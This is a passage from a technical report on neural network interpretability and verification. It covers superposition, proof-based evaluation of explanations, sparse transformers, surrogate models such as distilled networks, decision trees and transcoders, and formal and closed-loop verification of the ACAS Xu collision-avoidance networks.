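If only A is active, a ReLU with a threshold of 0.31 removes every false reading and leaves A at 0.69. If A and C are active together, the same threshold leaves only B, which is not active. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

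Neither of the two neurons has a clear meaning by itself. The first neuron's value is 1 for A, 0.31 for B and E, and −0.81 for C and D. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe a network like this as a highly compressed approximation of a much larger one in which each neuron represents a single feature. They add that experiments on such neurons are hard to interpret, because changing one affects every feature it carries.

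Superposition can occur in a single layer, but depth may make it worse in transformers. According to Elhage and colleagues, an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as there are numbers in the residual stream, the list of numbers a transformer keeps for each token. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, this list must therefore carry results from 100 times as many neurons as it has numbers. Elhage and colleagues expected such lists to be unusually hard to interpret.

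There is also a limit to how far superposition can shrink a network that computes with its features. Suppose a layer must rearrange 1,000 features, moving each to another feature's place, with a fixed code for the features. There are 1,000! possible rearrangements, and each needs different parameter values, so the parameters must hold at least log₂(1,000!) ≈ 8,530 bits, which takes at least 534 parameters at 16 bits each.

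A layer connecting n neurons to n others has n² weights and n biases, so at least 23 neurons are necessary, though 23 may not be enough. This count shows that superposition can save far more neurons than parameters. With 23 neurons, each would represent more than 40 features on average.

### From an explanation to a proof

An explanation of a network may sound convincing and still be wrong. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proposes a strict test, using the explanation to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how a researcher turns the explanation into a program that calculates this bound from the network's weights. A good explanation should make the calculation short and the bound close to the true accuracy.

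The experiments used one-layer, attention-only transformers trained to find the largest number in a list. As an invented example of how such a proof could work, suppose a network receives four numbers from 0 to 63. Its one attention head gives each number ten times the weight of the integer just below it, except that 41 gets only 2.5 times the weight of 40. The network outputs whichever number receives more than half of the total weight.

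The network is wrong only when the list contains one 41 and three 40s, because the 40s then have a combined weight of 3 against 2.5. This can happen in four orders. There are several ways to prove something about its accuracy:

- Run the network on all 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million. This requires no understanding and gives the exact accuracy.
- Compare each number's weight with that of the number below it. If the ratio is above 3, the number outweighs any three smaller ones, so the network is right whenever that number is the largest. Only 41 fails this check. The program makes 63 comparisons and proves an accuracy of at least 98.3%.
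- Also compare 41 with 39, which shows that the network is right when 41 is the largest number and there is no 40. This one extra comparison raises the guarantee to 99.88%.

Both short proofs rely on an explanation of how the head works. Their guarantees are lower than the true accuracy because they count every unproven input as an error. If the explanation were wrong and the head gave more weight to smaller numbers, nearly every comparison would fail and the guarantee would drop almost to zero. A wrong explanation thus weakens the guarantee but does not make it false, so an auditor could use this method to check a developer's explanation.

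*Compact Proofs* reports preliminary evidence from trained networks that greater understanding makes the proofs more efficient, and that how close the bound comes to the true accuracy measures how faithful the explanation is. However, the researchers could not greatly shorten the part of the proof about what the head copies, and the proofs produced no new kind of insight into the networks.

The main obstacle was what the paper calls "compounding structureless errors". A trained network's weights differ slightly from any neat algorithm, and the differences have no pattern that a short proof could summarize. A worst-case proof must therefore assume that they all push toward the wrong answer, much as interval bounds assume that opposite effects never cancel. The problem would probably get worse with each added layer, but the experiments covered only one-layer networks. The paper suggests estimating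 typical behavior instead of proving worst-case guarantees, but such estimates would be less useful for certification.

### Transformers with few connections

Researchers can also train a network to be easier to interpret. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

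Researchers tested sparse and dense transformers on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything outside it was frozen at its average value. The sparse model's circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections as those of an ordinary dense transformer with the same overall prediction quality. Removing only the circuit from the sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task, which is good evidence that the model relies on that circuit.

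The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron in the first layer detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. In layer 10, an attention head uses the first neuron's value to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The layers in between play no part in the circuit, so the number of layers in a network is only an upper limit on the number of steps in a particular explanation.

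Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. From this, Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give 0.02. The full model did fail on such lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is the paper's most useful result for an auditor, because analyzing one model's circuit revealed a fault in other models that had not been analyzed.

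Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they interpreted by hand for their apparent simplicity, and each took a researcher about a day. The components of the string circuit have a total of 41 connections to the rest of the network, so someone might find the circuit without knowing the task in advance. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283, and components omitted from the simplified description have another 1,217. For harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several neurons that also did other work. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that freezing parts at their average is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

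Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed total size made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both, since each neuron then had fewer connections. This suggests that undoing superposition takes many more neurons, even when the number of nonzero weights does not increase. The number of layers stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't show how depth affects readability.

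Frankle and Bau had found that moderate pruning left the number of recognizable units in an image classifier unchanged. The two findings are compatible because Gao and colleagues removed a far larger share of the weights, pruned throughout training, and counted connections rather than units.

Sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense ones of similar ability. Gao and colleagues could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and they doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable ones. As a possible workaround, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a translation between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model's answer changed as expected. A test on a different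 task had a weaker effect. Other researchers instead imitate parts of a dense network with simpler components called transcoders.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights instead of circuits. It reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers can be explained individually, which was not true of dense models. The paper also counts weights of zero as trivially interpretable. If 99.9% of a model's weights are zero, that alone would make 99.9% of them interpretable, so the share among nonzero weights is more informative. Even if every weight were explained, a reader would still have to work out how the weights combine across layers.

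## Tests of replacing a deep network with a simpler one

A developer who can't make a deep network readable can try to build a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network, such as a shallow network, a decision tree or a set of rules. The developer can deploy the surrogate in place of the network, or keep using the network and have an auditor examine the surrogate. The second option is riskier because the two models may differ on the inputs the auditor cares about.

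### Shallow students of deep teachers

Ba and Caruana (2013), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, trained networks with one hidden layer to imitate deep ones, a method called distillation or model compression. The deep network, or teacher, scores every possible answer for each example, and the second network, or student, learns to reproduce those scores. The scores contain more information than a label, which only identifies the right answer. For a photograph of a cat, they also show that it resembles a dog more than a truck.

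Their main test used TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech in which the networks had to identify individual speech sounds.

| Network | Trained on | Parameters | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 8,000 neurons | Labels | 12 million | 23.1% |
| Three hidden layers, 6,000 neurons | Labels | 12 million | 21.9% |
| One hidden layer, 8,000 neurons | Teacher's scores | 12 million | 21.6% |
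| One hidden layer, 400,000 neurons | Teacher's scores | 180 million | 20.0% |
| Convolutional, four hidden layers | Labels | 13 million | 19.5% |
| Nine convolutional networks, averaged (the teacher) | Labels | 125 million | 18.5% |

The small shallow student slightly outperformed the network with three hidden layers, although a shallow network of the same size did worse when trained on labels. Ba and Caruana conclude that the usual training methods limit shallow networks more than their capacity does. But the comparison favors the student because, unlike the deep network, it learned from the averaged outputs of nine networks. A deep network trained the same way might have improved too. A shallow student needed about fourteen times as many parameters as the convolutional network to come close to its performance.

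Shallow students did worse on photographs. In *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?*, Urban, Geras and colleagues (2016) revisited Ba and Caruana's earlier test on CIFAR-10, where a student with one convolutional layer had an error rate of 14.2%, against 11.0% for its teacher. The student had about 70 million parameters. Ba and Caruana list only 35,000 for a single deep network of the kind that made up the teacher. That figure must be too low, because the network's last hidden layer has 1,000 neurons with at least 128 inputs each, or at least 128,000 weights. Urban and colleagues put the figure at 2.1 million, which makes the student about 30 times larger than one such network.

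Urban and colleagues used a stronger teacher, an average of 16 deep networks with 93.8% accuracy, and gave every student a fixed number of parameters. For each kind of student, a program searched for the best layer widths and training settings, so poor tuning is a less likely explanation for any failure. The table shows the students' accuracy.

| Student | 1 million parameters | 10 million | 31.6 million |
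|---|---|---|---|
| No convolution, one hidden layer | 65.8% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| No convolution, two hidden layers | 66.2% | 73.4% | 74.3% |
| No convolution, five hidden layers | 66.4% | 71.4% | 71.5% |
| One convolutional layer | 84.5% | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| Two convolutional layers | 87.9% | 90.0% | 90.3% |
| Three convolutional layers | 90.7% | 91.9% | 92.3% |
| Four convolutional layers | 91.3% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

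No student network without convolutional layers reached 75% accuracy, and extra depth barely helped these networks. Among the convolutional students, every added layer improved accuracy, and the smallest student with two convolutional layers was more accurate than the largest with one.

The parameter limits partly explain why convolution was necessary. A convolutional layer with 128 filters of 3 × 3 pixels has about 3,600 parameters, because it reuses the same weights across the image. A fully connected layer would need about 403 million weights to do the same calculation, because it would connect 3,072 inputs to 131,072 neurons. The students without convolution had too few parameters to copy even one such layer exactly.

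Each convolutional student also had one ordinary hidden layer, so the deepest had five hidden layers in total. With 10 million parameters, it came within 0.2 percentage points of the accuracy of the best single deep network, which had ten hidden layers and 5.3 million parameters. On this task, a developer could, with little loss of accuracy, halve the depth but not reduce it to one hidden layer.

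Accuracy does not show how closely a student copies its teacher. The student and teacher in the earlier CIFAR-10 test had error rates of 14.2% and 11.0%, so they could have disagreed on anywhere from 3.2% to 25.2% of the test images. Both papers were about accuracy, so they do not show whether the students were easier to inspect or verify.

### Trees trained by a network

A decision tree is a more natural surrogate when a person has to read it. In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) trained a tree to imitate a network that recognizes MNIST digits. At each branching point, the tree multiplies the 784 pixel values by a set of weights called a filter, sums the results, adds a bias, and converts the total into a probability of taking the right-hand branch. Each endpoint, or leaf, holds fixed probabilities for the ten digits. Because the branching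 is probabilistic, gradient descent can adjust the whole tree at once.

A tree with eight levels reached 94.45% accuracy when trained on labels, and 96.76% when trained on a mixture of labels and the network's predictions. The network's accuracy was 99.21%, so even the better tree made about four times as many errors. On a set of letters described by numerical measurements, training a tree to imitate networks raised its accuracy from 78.0% to 81.0%, while the networks scored 95.9%.

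The tree classifies an image using only the most probable leaf, so the explanation consists of the eight filters on the path to that leaf. These filters contain 6,272 weights, but a reader can view each one as a picture. In a smaller tree, one filter distinguished 3 from 8 by detecting the strokes that would close up the 3. Averaging all the leaves made the tree slightly more accurate, but Frosst and Hinton used a single leaf because an explanation would otherwise have involved every filter in the tree. Their examples are persuasive, but they did not test whether people could predict the tree's decisions from its filters.

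They intended the tree to replace the network in use, so its explanations describe the model that makes the decisions.

### Verifying a controller

A tree can also make verification easier. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, developed a method called VIPER for networks that control a machine or play a game. It extracts a tree from the network's policy, the rule that chooses an action in each situation:

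1. Let the current policy play, and record the situations it meets. The network plays in the first round, and the latest tree plays after that.
2. Label each situation with the action the network would choose.
3. Add these examples to the earlier ones, and draw a training set in which situations where a wrong action would be costly appear more often.
4. Train a tree on this set, then repeat. At the end, keep the tree that performs best.

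The tree needs examples from its own games because its mistakes lead to situations that the network would never reach. The third step weights examples by the network's estimate of the difference in future reward between the best and worst actions. In the video game Pong, this difference is large when the ball is about to pass the paddle and small when the ball is far away.

For Pong, VIPER produced a 769-node decision tree that achieved a perfect score. An older method, which ignored how serious each mistake was, needed 7,967 nodes. The tree received seven numbers describing the ball and paddle, while the original network received images.

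Such a tree is easy to verify because each leaf covers a simple range of inputs. Suppose the ball is at position 5 with speed 0.7, and the nearest leaf with a different action requires a position of at most 4.2 and a speed of at least 1. To reach that leaf, the position must fall by 0.8 and the speed must rise by 0.3, so the action cannot change unless some input changes by at least 0.8. A program can check every leaf this way, which took under 3 seconds per situation for the Pong tree. The solver Reluplex was run in the same five situations on a separately trained neural network that used the seven numbers. It took between 12 and 649 seconds in four of them and ran out of time after an hour in the fifth. However, the tree and the network did not compute the same function.

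Bastani and colleagues also proved a stronger property in a simplified version of Pong, where a single player keeps a ball from falling past the paddle. They assumed a minimum vertical speed for the ball, so it had to return to the upper half of the screen within 40 steps unless the paddle missed it. A proof for those 40 steps covers a game of any length, because the same argument applies after each return.

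The extracted tree had 31 nodes and played perfectly in tests, but the solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues fixed this by adding one test at the top of the tree. They then proved, in under 5 seconds, that the repaired tree never loses.

Verifiable trees can still be hard to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people can always trace the rules behind an action in a large VIPER tree but can't do the calculations themselves. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not offer the best trade-off between size and performance. VIPER's tree for controlling a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and still earned about 4% less reward than the network.

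### What a proof about a surrogate covers

The Pong proof would be useful to anyone who deployed the tree, but it does not cover the network used to train it. In a footnote, Bastani and colleagues report that the original network did not have the flaw they found in the tree, but that they had no way of knowing whether it had others.

A proof about a surrogate therefore applies to the system in use only if the developer deploys the surrogate or someone proves that the two models are equivalent or, for some properties, close enough. For example, if an auditor proves that a surrogate's output is always at least 0.85 and never differs from the network's by more than 0.03 on any permitted input, then the network's output on those inputs must be at least 0.82.

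But proving the 0.03 limit means verifying the difference between the two models, which requires analyzing the deep network too. Froese and colleagues proved that there is no fast general method even for deciding whether two networks compute the same function if either has two hidden layers. An auditor who only wants to check one property might as well verify the deep network directly. The surrogate could save time if she can prove the limit once and use it for many properties.

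Sampling gives weaker evidence that the surrogate matches the network. If they agree on 300 randomly chosen inputs, an auditor can be about 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than 1% of inputs of the same kind. This can support an estimate of how often the network fails, but not a claim about every input. The surrogate can also help her look for faults in the network, because she can check any failure she finds in the surrogate by running the network once on the same input.

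### Exact conversion into rules

Some conversions preserve the network's function exactly, so anything proved about the converted model also holds for the network. Researchers have worked on extracting rules from networks for decades, and *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) cites examples from the 1990s. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) studies networks whose inputs and neuron outputs are all 0 or 1, so each neuron amounts to a logical rule.

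They give the example of a neuron that outputs 1 when

1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52.

Suppose A means that an applicant has a steady income, B that she has a clean credit record, and C that she has unpaid debts. To extract the rule, one checks the possible cases:

1. Without debts, income gives 1.15 and a clean record gives 0.95, so either is enough. With neither, the total is 0, which is too low.
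2. With debts, income alone gives 0.10 and a clean record alone gives −0.10, so neither is enough. Together they give 1.05, which is enough.
3. The rule is therefore "no debts, and income or a clean record; or debts, and both income and a clean record".

The rule does not include the weights, and a neuron with weights 1, 1 and −1 and a threshold of 1 has the same rule. For a whole network, a program extracts a rule for each neuron, then replaces every mention of a hidden neuron in later rules with that neuron's rule.

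With many inputs, checking every case takes too long, so the program builds a decision diagram instead. It reads the inputs in a fixed order and keeps a running total of their weights. Branches with the same total can merge, because the remaining inputs will affect them in the same way. If the weights are whole numbers, the size of the diagram is at most proportional to the number of inputs times the sum of the absolute values of the weights and threshold. Each extra digit in the weights makes this limit about ten times larger.

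Shi and colleagues tested this on single neurons that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s in images of 16 × 16 black or white pixels. With weights rounded to two digits, the neurons were 98.6% accurate. With weights rounded to five digits, the program ran out of memory for all ten neurons they tried. The smaller diagrams were exact copies only of the rounded neurons, so a proof about a diagram would not cover the original neuron.

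Shi and colleagues then converted small networks with two convolutional hidden layers into sentential decision diagrams, a knowledge-compilation format that allows fast queries. A network that was 98.74% accurate at telling 0s from 1s became a diagram with 5,900 nodes. They used the diagram to find three white pixels in one image of a 0 that guaranteed the network's answer, whatever the other 253 pixels were. When they kept those three pixels and filled in the rest to look like a 1, the network still classified the image as a 0.

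The diagrams also showed that two networks with similar accuracy differed in how easily pixel changes could alter their answers. The networks had the same shape but were trained from different starting weights to distinguish 1s from 2s, and they were 98.18% and 96.93% accurate. Altering the first network's answer took an average of 11.77 pixel changes across all 2²⁵⁶ possible images, compared with 3.62 for the second. Most of those images look like random noise, but the first network's answers were also harder to alter on real test images, taking 4.47 changes compared with 2.61. The first network's diagram had 1,298 nodes and the second's had 203, so the size of an exact conversion can vary widely even between networks of equal depth.

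Combining the neurons' rules is the main obstacle to converting larger networks. Joining two sentential decision diagrams takes time proportional to the product of their sizes, and a long series of joins can take exponential time. Shi and colleagues also trained their networks with smooth activations and then replaced these with on-off ones. The diagrams match only the on-off networks, so a developer who wants to rely on the diagrams must deploy those networks.

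### One leaf for every piece

One can also convert a ReLU network exactly into a tree by turning each neuron's threshold into a test. Once the tests along a path determine whether each neuron is on or off, the network is linear for inputs that follow that path, so the leaf needs only a linear formula.

For inputs between 0 and 1, the ten-fold tent map needs one test per layer, which checks whether the value reaching that layer is above 1/2. For x = 0.3, the tests in terms of the original input are whether x is above 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.375, and so on. After ten tests, the path reaches the formula y = 308 − 1,024x, which gives 0.8.

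A reader may find this path easier to follow than the ten layers, because every test refers directly to x. But the tree has 1,023 tests with one number each and 1,024 leaves with two numbers each, for a total of 3,071 numbers, compared with 61 parameters in the deep network. The version with one hidden layer, which also lists every piece separately, is almost the same size as the tree, with 3,073 parameters.

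A decision tree equivalent to a network with n neurons could need up to 2ⁿ leaves, though trained networks may need far fewer. For the small two-input networks that Hanin and Rolnick trained, a tree with one leaf per activation region would be large but manageable. With hundreds of inputs, the number of regions may be much larger. Each path through the tree is also harder to read, because every test compares a weighted sum of all the inputs with a threshold.

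*Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) considers the more favorable case in which a decision tree can represent what the network has learned. Finding the tree from the network's outputs alone can be hard, so the paper presents an algorithm that also uses the network's internal values. The algorithm runs in polynomial time if those values represent the tree's intermediate steps in a suitable form. Hidden layers can therefore help in finding a simple surrogate, even if people can't easily read them.

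### Replacing parts of a language model

Exact conversion is not feasible for large language models, so researchers have replaced only some of their parts. A transcoder is a much wider layer trained to imitate an MLP layer, with only a few of its neurons active at a time. These neurons, called features, are often easier to interpret than the original ones, because the extra width allows separate concepts to have their own features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* reports training transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

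Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic developed cross-layer transcoders in *Circuit Tracing*. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated MLP output of that layer and every later one. The original attention heads stay in place. The table shows the largest transcoders they trained for two models.

| Model | Features | Average active per token | Reconstruction error |
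|---|---|---|---|
| Small model with 18 layers | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

Replacing all the MLP layers in the 18-layer model with features left its most likely next token unchanged in 50% of test cases. The test included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Proving something about the replacement would still show little about the original model.

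To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back the part of each layer's output that the replacement misses and hold the attention patterns fixed. The replacement then gives exactly the same output as the model. They use it to draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly the active features influence one another and the output. In one test, they asked the model to complete an acronym for the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", with the N already given. The graph contained features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", which led to features that promote their first letters and then to the answer, "DAG".

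The added corrections make the outputs match, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right. A better test is to change a feature's value in the replacement, make the corresponding change in the original model, and compare the effects. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the effects was about 0.8. The differences compounded over further layers, so the graphs were less reliable at predicting effects far from the change. The features' estimated influence on one another predicted the measured effects fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

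The corrections also appear in the graph as unexplained sources of influence. In one case, the model refused a malware request that was disguised with odd spelling and capital letters. Almost everything the graph showed on the disguised words was unexplained, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from. Transcoders are likely to imitate the model poorly on unusual inputs like this one, which may particularly interest an auditor.

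Holding the attention patterns fixed hides another part of the computation. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt" again, the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" makes "Sally" more likely to come next, but not why the model attended to that earlier word. Elhage and colleagues had explained this step in their two-layer transformer.

Cross-layer features also make the graph shallower than the model. In an example about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when each layer had its own transcoder. Shorter paths make the graph easier to read, especially when several layers only strengthen the same signal, but they can also leave out real steps. On one prompt, the per-layer graph showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, which the cross-layer graph omitted.

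Researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and Decode have since replicated and extended work on attribution graphs, according to Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability research. A later paper, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, tests whether the missing steps are a problem, using a toy model that computes logical functions in a known way. The transcoder could turn a circuit with several steps into a sum of one-step circuits that produced the same behavior.

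A hypothetical example shows why training might favor an unfaithful transcoder. Suppose a network's first layer detects "A and B", and its second layer combines the result with C to detect "A and B and C". When all three are present, a faithful transcoder needs two active features, one for each layer. An unfaithful one can use a single first-layer feature for "A and B and C" that contributes to both layers' outputs, plus another for "A and B without C". Only one of these two features is active at a time. Training penalizes active features, so it favors the unfaithful version.

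Both versions give the same outputs, but they differ in the predicted effect of suppressing the first layer's signal for "A and B". If an auditor suppresses it, the network's second layer can no longer detect the combination, whereas the unfaithful transcoder's second layer does not depend on that signal, so the graph predicts no change in its output.

The evidence from real language models is preliminary. The paper reports that per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behavior, but a forum version describes the work as a one-week project. Still, the toy model shows that a transcoder can reproduce a network's behavior while misrepresenting how its layers work together.

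## The certification record in aviation and regulation

Engineers sometimes replace a readable model with a compact deep network. The best-documented case is ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Its developers compressed a very large table of advice into small networks, which researchers have used to test verification tools ever since.

### A table too large to fly

ACAS Xu takes seven inputs: the distance to another aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's direction and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the system's own previous advice. It then advises a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) or a strong turn (3 degrees per second) to the left or right, or reports "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed.

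*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes how this advice was originally stored. A program scored all five options in advance for millions of situations, producing a table of hundreds of gigabytes. Removing entries where the scores changed smoothly left 120 million situations with five scores each, or about 2.4 gigabytes. That was still too large for existing certified aircraft computers, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. There was no formal memory limit, but a version under 120 megabytes would have been small enough.

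The table's 600 million scores are too many for a person to read, but each one has a clear meaning. The system uses the nearest entry for any input that falls between entries, so a program can easily scan a finite list to test whether the table's advice follows a given rule for every possible input.

Julian and colleagues considered decision trees the best alternative to a neural network. Trees of up to 100 megabytes changed the recommended advice in more than 6% of the table's situations. A network with six hidden layers and about 600,000 parameters changed it in 2% and took up 2.4 megabytes. The more readable model was larger and less accurate. However, the network only approximates the table, and the case involves no shallow network, so it is evidence about compactness rather than depth.

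### Why there are 45 networks

The single network took 50 times as long as the table to produce advice. One run took 0.6 milliseconds on a modern computer, but aircraft computers are slower, and with up to 30 intruders nearby the system might need hundreds of runs every second. Julian and colleagues tried pruning the network, but its errors had doubled by the time they removed 60% of the connections, and the speedup would still have been too small.

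They instead trained 45 networks, one for each combination of nine times until loss of vertical separation and five previous advisories. Only one network runs at a time. Each has six hidden layers, with 45 neurons per layer in the paper and 50 in the version other researchers tested. Together they have about as many parameters as the single large network, but they produce advice 3% faster than the table.

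The developers made the split because of hardware constraints, but Kuper and colleagues point out that it also simplified verification. Each network takes five inputs instead of seven, and a verifier can analyze 300 neurons at a time. A short list shows which network handles which case, so this part of the system's logic is easy to read.

In 10 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near collision was about 25% higher with the first set of 45 networks than with the table. Julian and colleagues compared the networks' scores with the table's and found large errors around a band of situations in which the table abruptly penalizes "clear of conflict". ReLU networks compute continuous functions, so they reproduce such jumps poorly. The researchers removed the penalty from the training data and had the system calculate it separately with a formula. After this and one other change to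 training, near collisions were slightly less likely than with the table, but the system reversed its turning advice in 3.1% of encounters, compared with 2.7% for the table.

The table helped because it gave a correct score for every situation. An inspector with only the networks could have run the same simulations and noticed the near collisions, but would have had no reference to show where the networks' scores were wrong.

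### What Reluplex proved

Simulations cannot rule out bad advice in situations that nobody simulated. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used their solver to check ten properties of the 45 networks. The table shows seven of these properties. In these networks, the lowest score marks the best advice.

| Property | Networks tested | Result | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Held for 41, timed out for 4 | 110 hours |
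| In similar situations, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Held for 1, failed for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Held for all | 8 and 3.5 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | 1 | Held | 5 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
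| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was a weak left turn, the advice is the same or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Failed | 11 hours |

The other three properties each held for the one network tested, and the slowest check took 50 hours. Altogether, the solver spent about ten days on the checks it completed. Katz and colleagues found that the solver often needed to split only about 10% of the neurons into cases before it could settle the rest.

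The two failures had different consequences. The second property failed because the networks strongly favor repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues report that this behavior was judged acceptable. The other failure was a real disagreement with the lookup table, which simulations had also shown, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The solver could produce a counterexample in both cases, but someone who understood the system had to decide whether the network or the property was wrong.

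Katz and colleagues also warn that their program uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, so its results are not strictly guaranteed to be correct.

The time needed for a proof depended heavily on the range of inputs. For one of the networks, proving that the advice stayed the same as the inputs varied around a chosen point took 6 seconds for the smallest range and about 4 hours for one ten times as wide.

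The networks are now small by the standards of verification research. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) still lists them among the competition's regular tests, with 13,000 parameters and five inputs each. The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters. The rules allow at most six hours in total for each set of problems, so the organizers expect tools to work far faster than Reluplex did in 2017.

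### Why correct answers can still lead to a collision

Each of these proofs concerns a single answer from a single network. In flight, the system gives advice every second, the aircraft turns, and the next answer depends on its new position. The previous advice also determines which network runs next.

Even if the system has been proved never to report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead, it could still alternate every second between advising a strong left turn and a strong right turn. Every answer would satisfy the property, but the aircraft would fly almost straight toward the intruder. Ruling this out requires closed-loop verification, in which a proof covers the networks and the aircraft's motion together.

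Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted such a proof. They made the problem as easy as possible for the system by assuming perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They defined a near collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation, and worked backwards from there:

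1. Divide all possible near collisions into small groups by position, speed, heading and previous advice. The first attempt used about 1.27 million groups.
2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier situations to a grid, run the networks on them, and discard any in which the networks would have given different advice.
4. Repeat until no situations remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active. In the second case, the program has found a complete path to a near collision.

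The method runs the networks without analyzing their weights, so it works for any depth or design. An extra layer makes each run slightly longer. Adding inputs increases the total time much more, because each one multiplies the number of grid points to check.

The program usually found a path to a near collision in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed such paths without rounding, the original networks failed too. In one case, a slow aircraft started turning as soon as the intruder came within range but could not get out of the way in time. In another, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system turned it back. In a third, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near collision, as the intruder's relative angle passed from −180° to 180°. These two angles are the same direction but very different inputs to the network,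 and Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

That third fault comes from how the developers encoded an angle, so making the networks shallower would not remove it. The compression may not have caused the other failures either, because Bak and Tran analyzed the networks and not the original table. They suggest that a longer operating range might have prevented the first near collision.

The researchers could prove safety only under narrower conditions. Under their assumptions, the system with rounded inputs never causes a near collision if its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes on a large server. They found a failure in the original system at 964 feet per second.

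This proof covers only the version that rounds its inputs, so a developer relying on the proof would have to build the rounding into the aircraft. Bak and Tran argue that such a system could be attractive for certification because it behaves like a large lookup table. It would use little memory, like the networks, but a program could check it by trying a finite list of inputs, as with the original table.

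Random simulation was much worse at finding the extreme cases. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million encounters, the number used in earlier safety assessments. When the two aircraft stayed at the same altitude, each batch produced about 17 near collisions. When their altitudes were converging, each batch produced an average of 0.07, so most had none. A developer could therefore run a million simulations without seeing a failure, even though an attempt to prove the system safe finds one within a minute.

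### Closed-loop verification in 2026

Closed-loop tools also have an annual competition. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on twelve problems. The problems include VerticalCAS, a system related to ACAS Xu, but not ACAS Xu itself. VerticalCAS advises pilots to climb or descend and consists of nine networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 neurons.

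In the VerticalCAS problem, an aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above an intruder and descends toward it. Three tools tried to determine whether the aircraft stays at least 100 feet away vertically for ten seconds, and each answer took less than 0.4 seconds. When the pilot chose the middle of the allowed accelerations, the aircraft stayed far enough away if it started descending at 19.5 or 22.5 feet per second, but not at 25.5 or 28.5.

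The failures do not show that the networks gave bad advice. An aircraft that starts 129 feet above the intruder, descending at 25.5 feet per second, is only 99.5 feet above it after two seconds even with the strongest upward acceleration in the problem, so no advice could have kept it 100 feet away. An auditor who sees a closed-loop failure must therefore check whether any controller could have avoided it.

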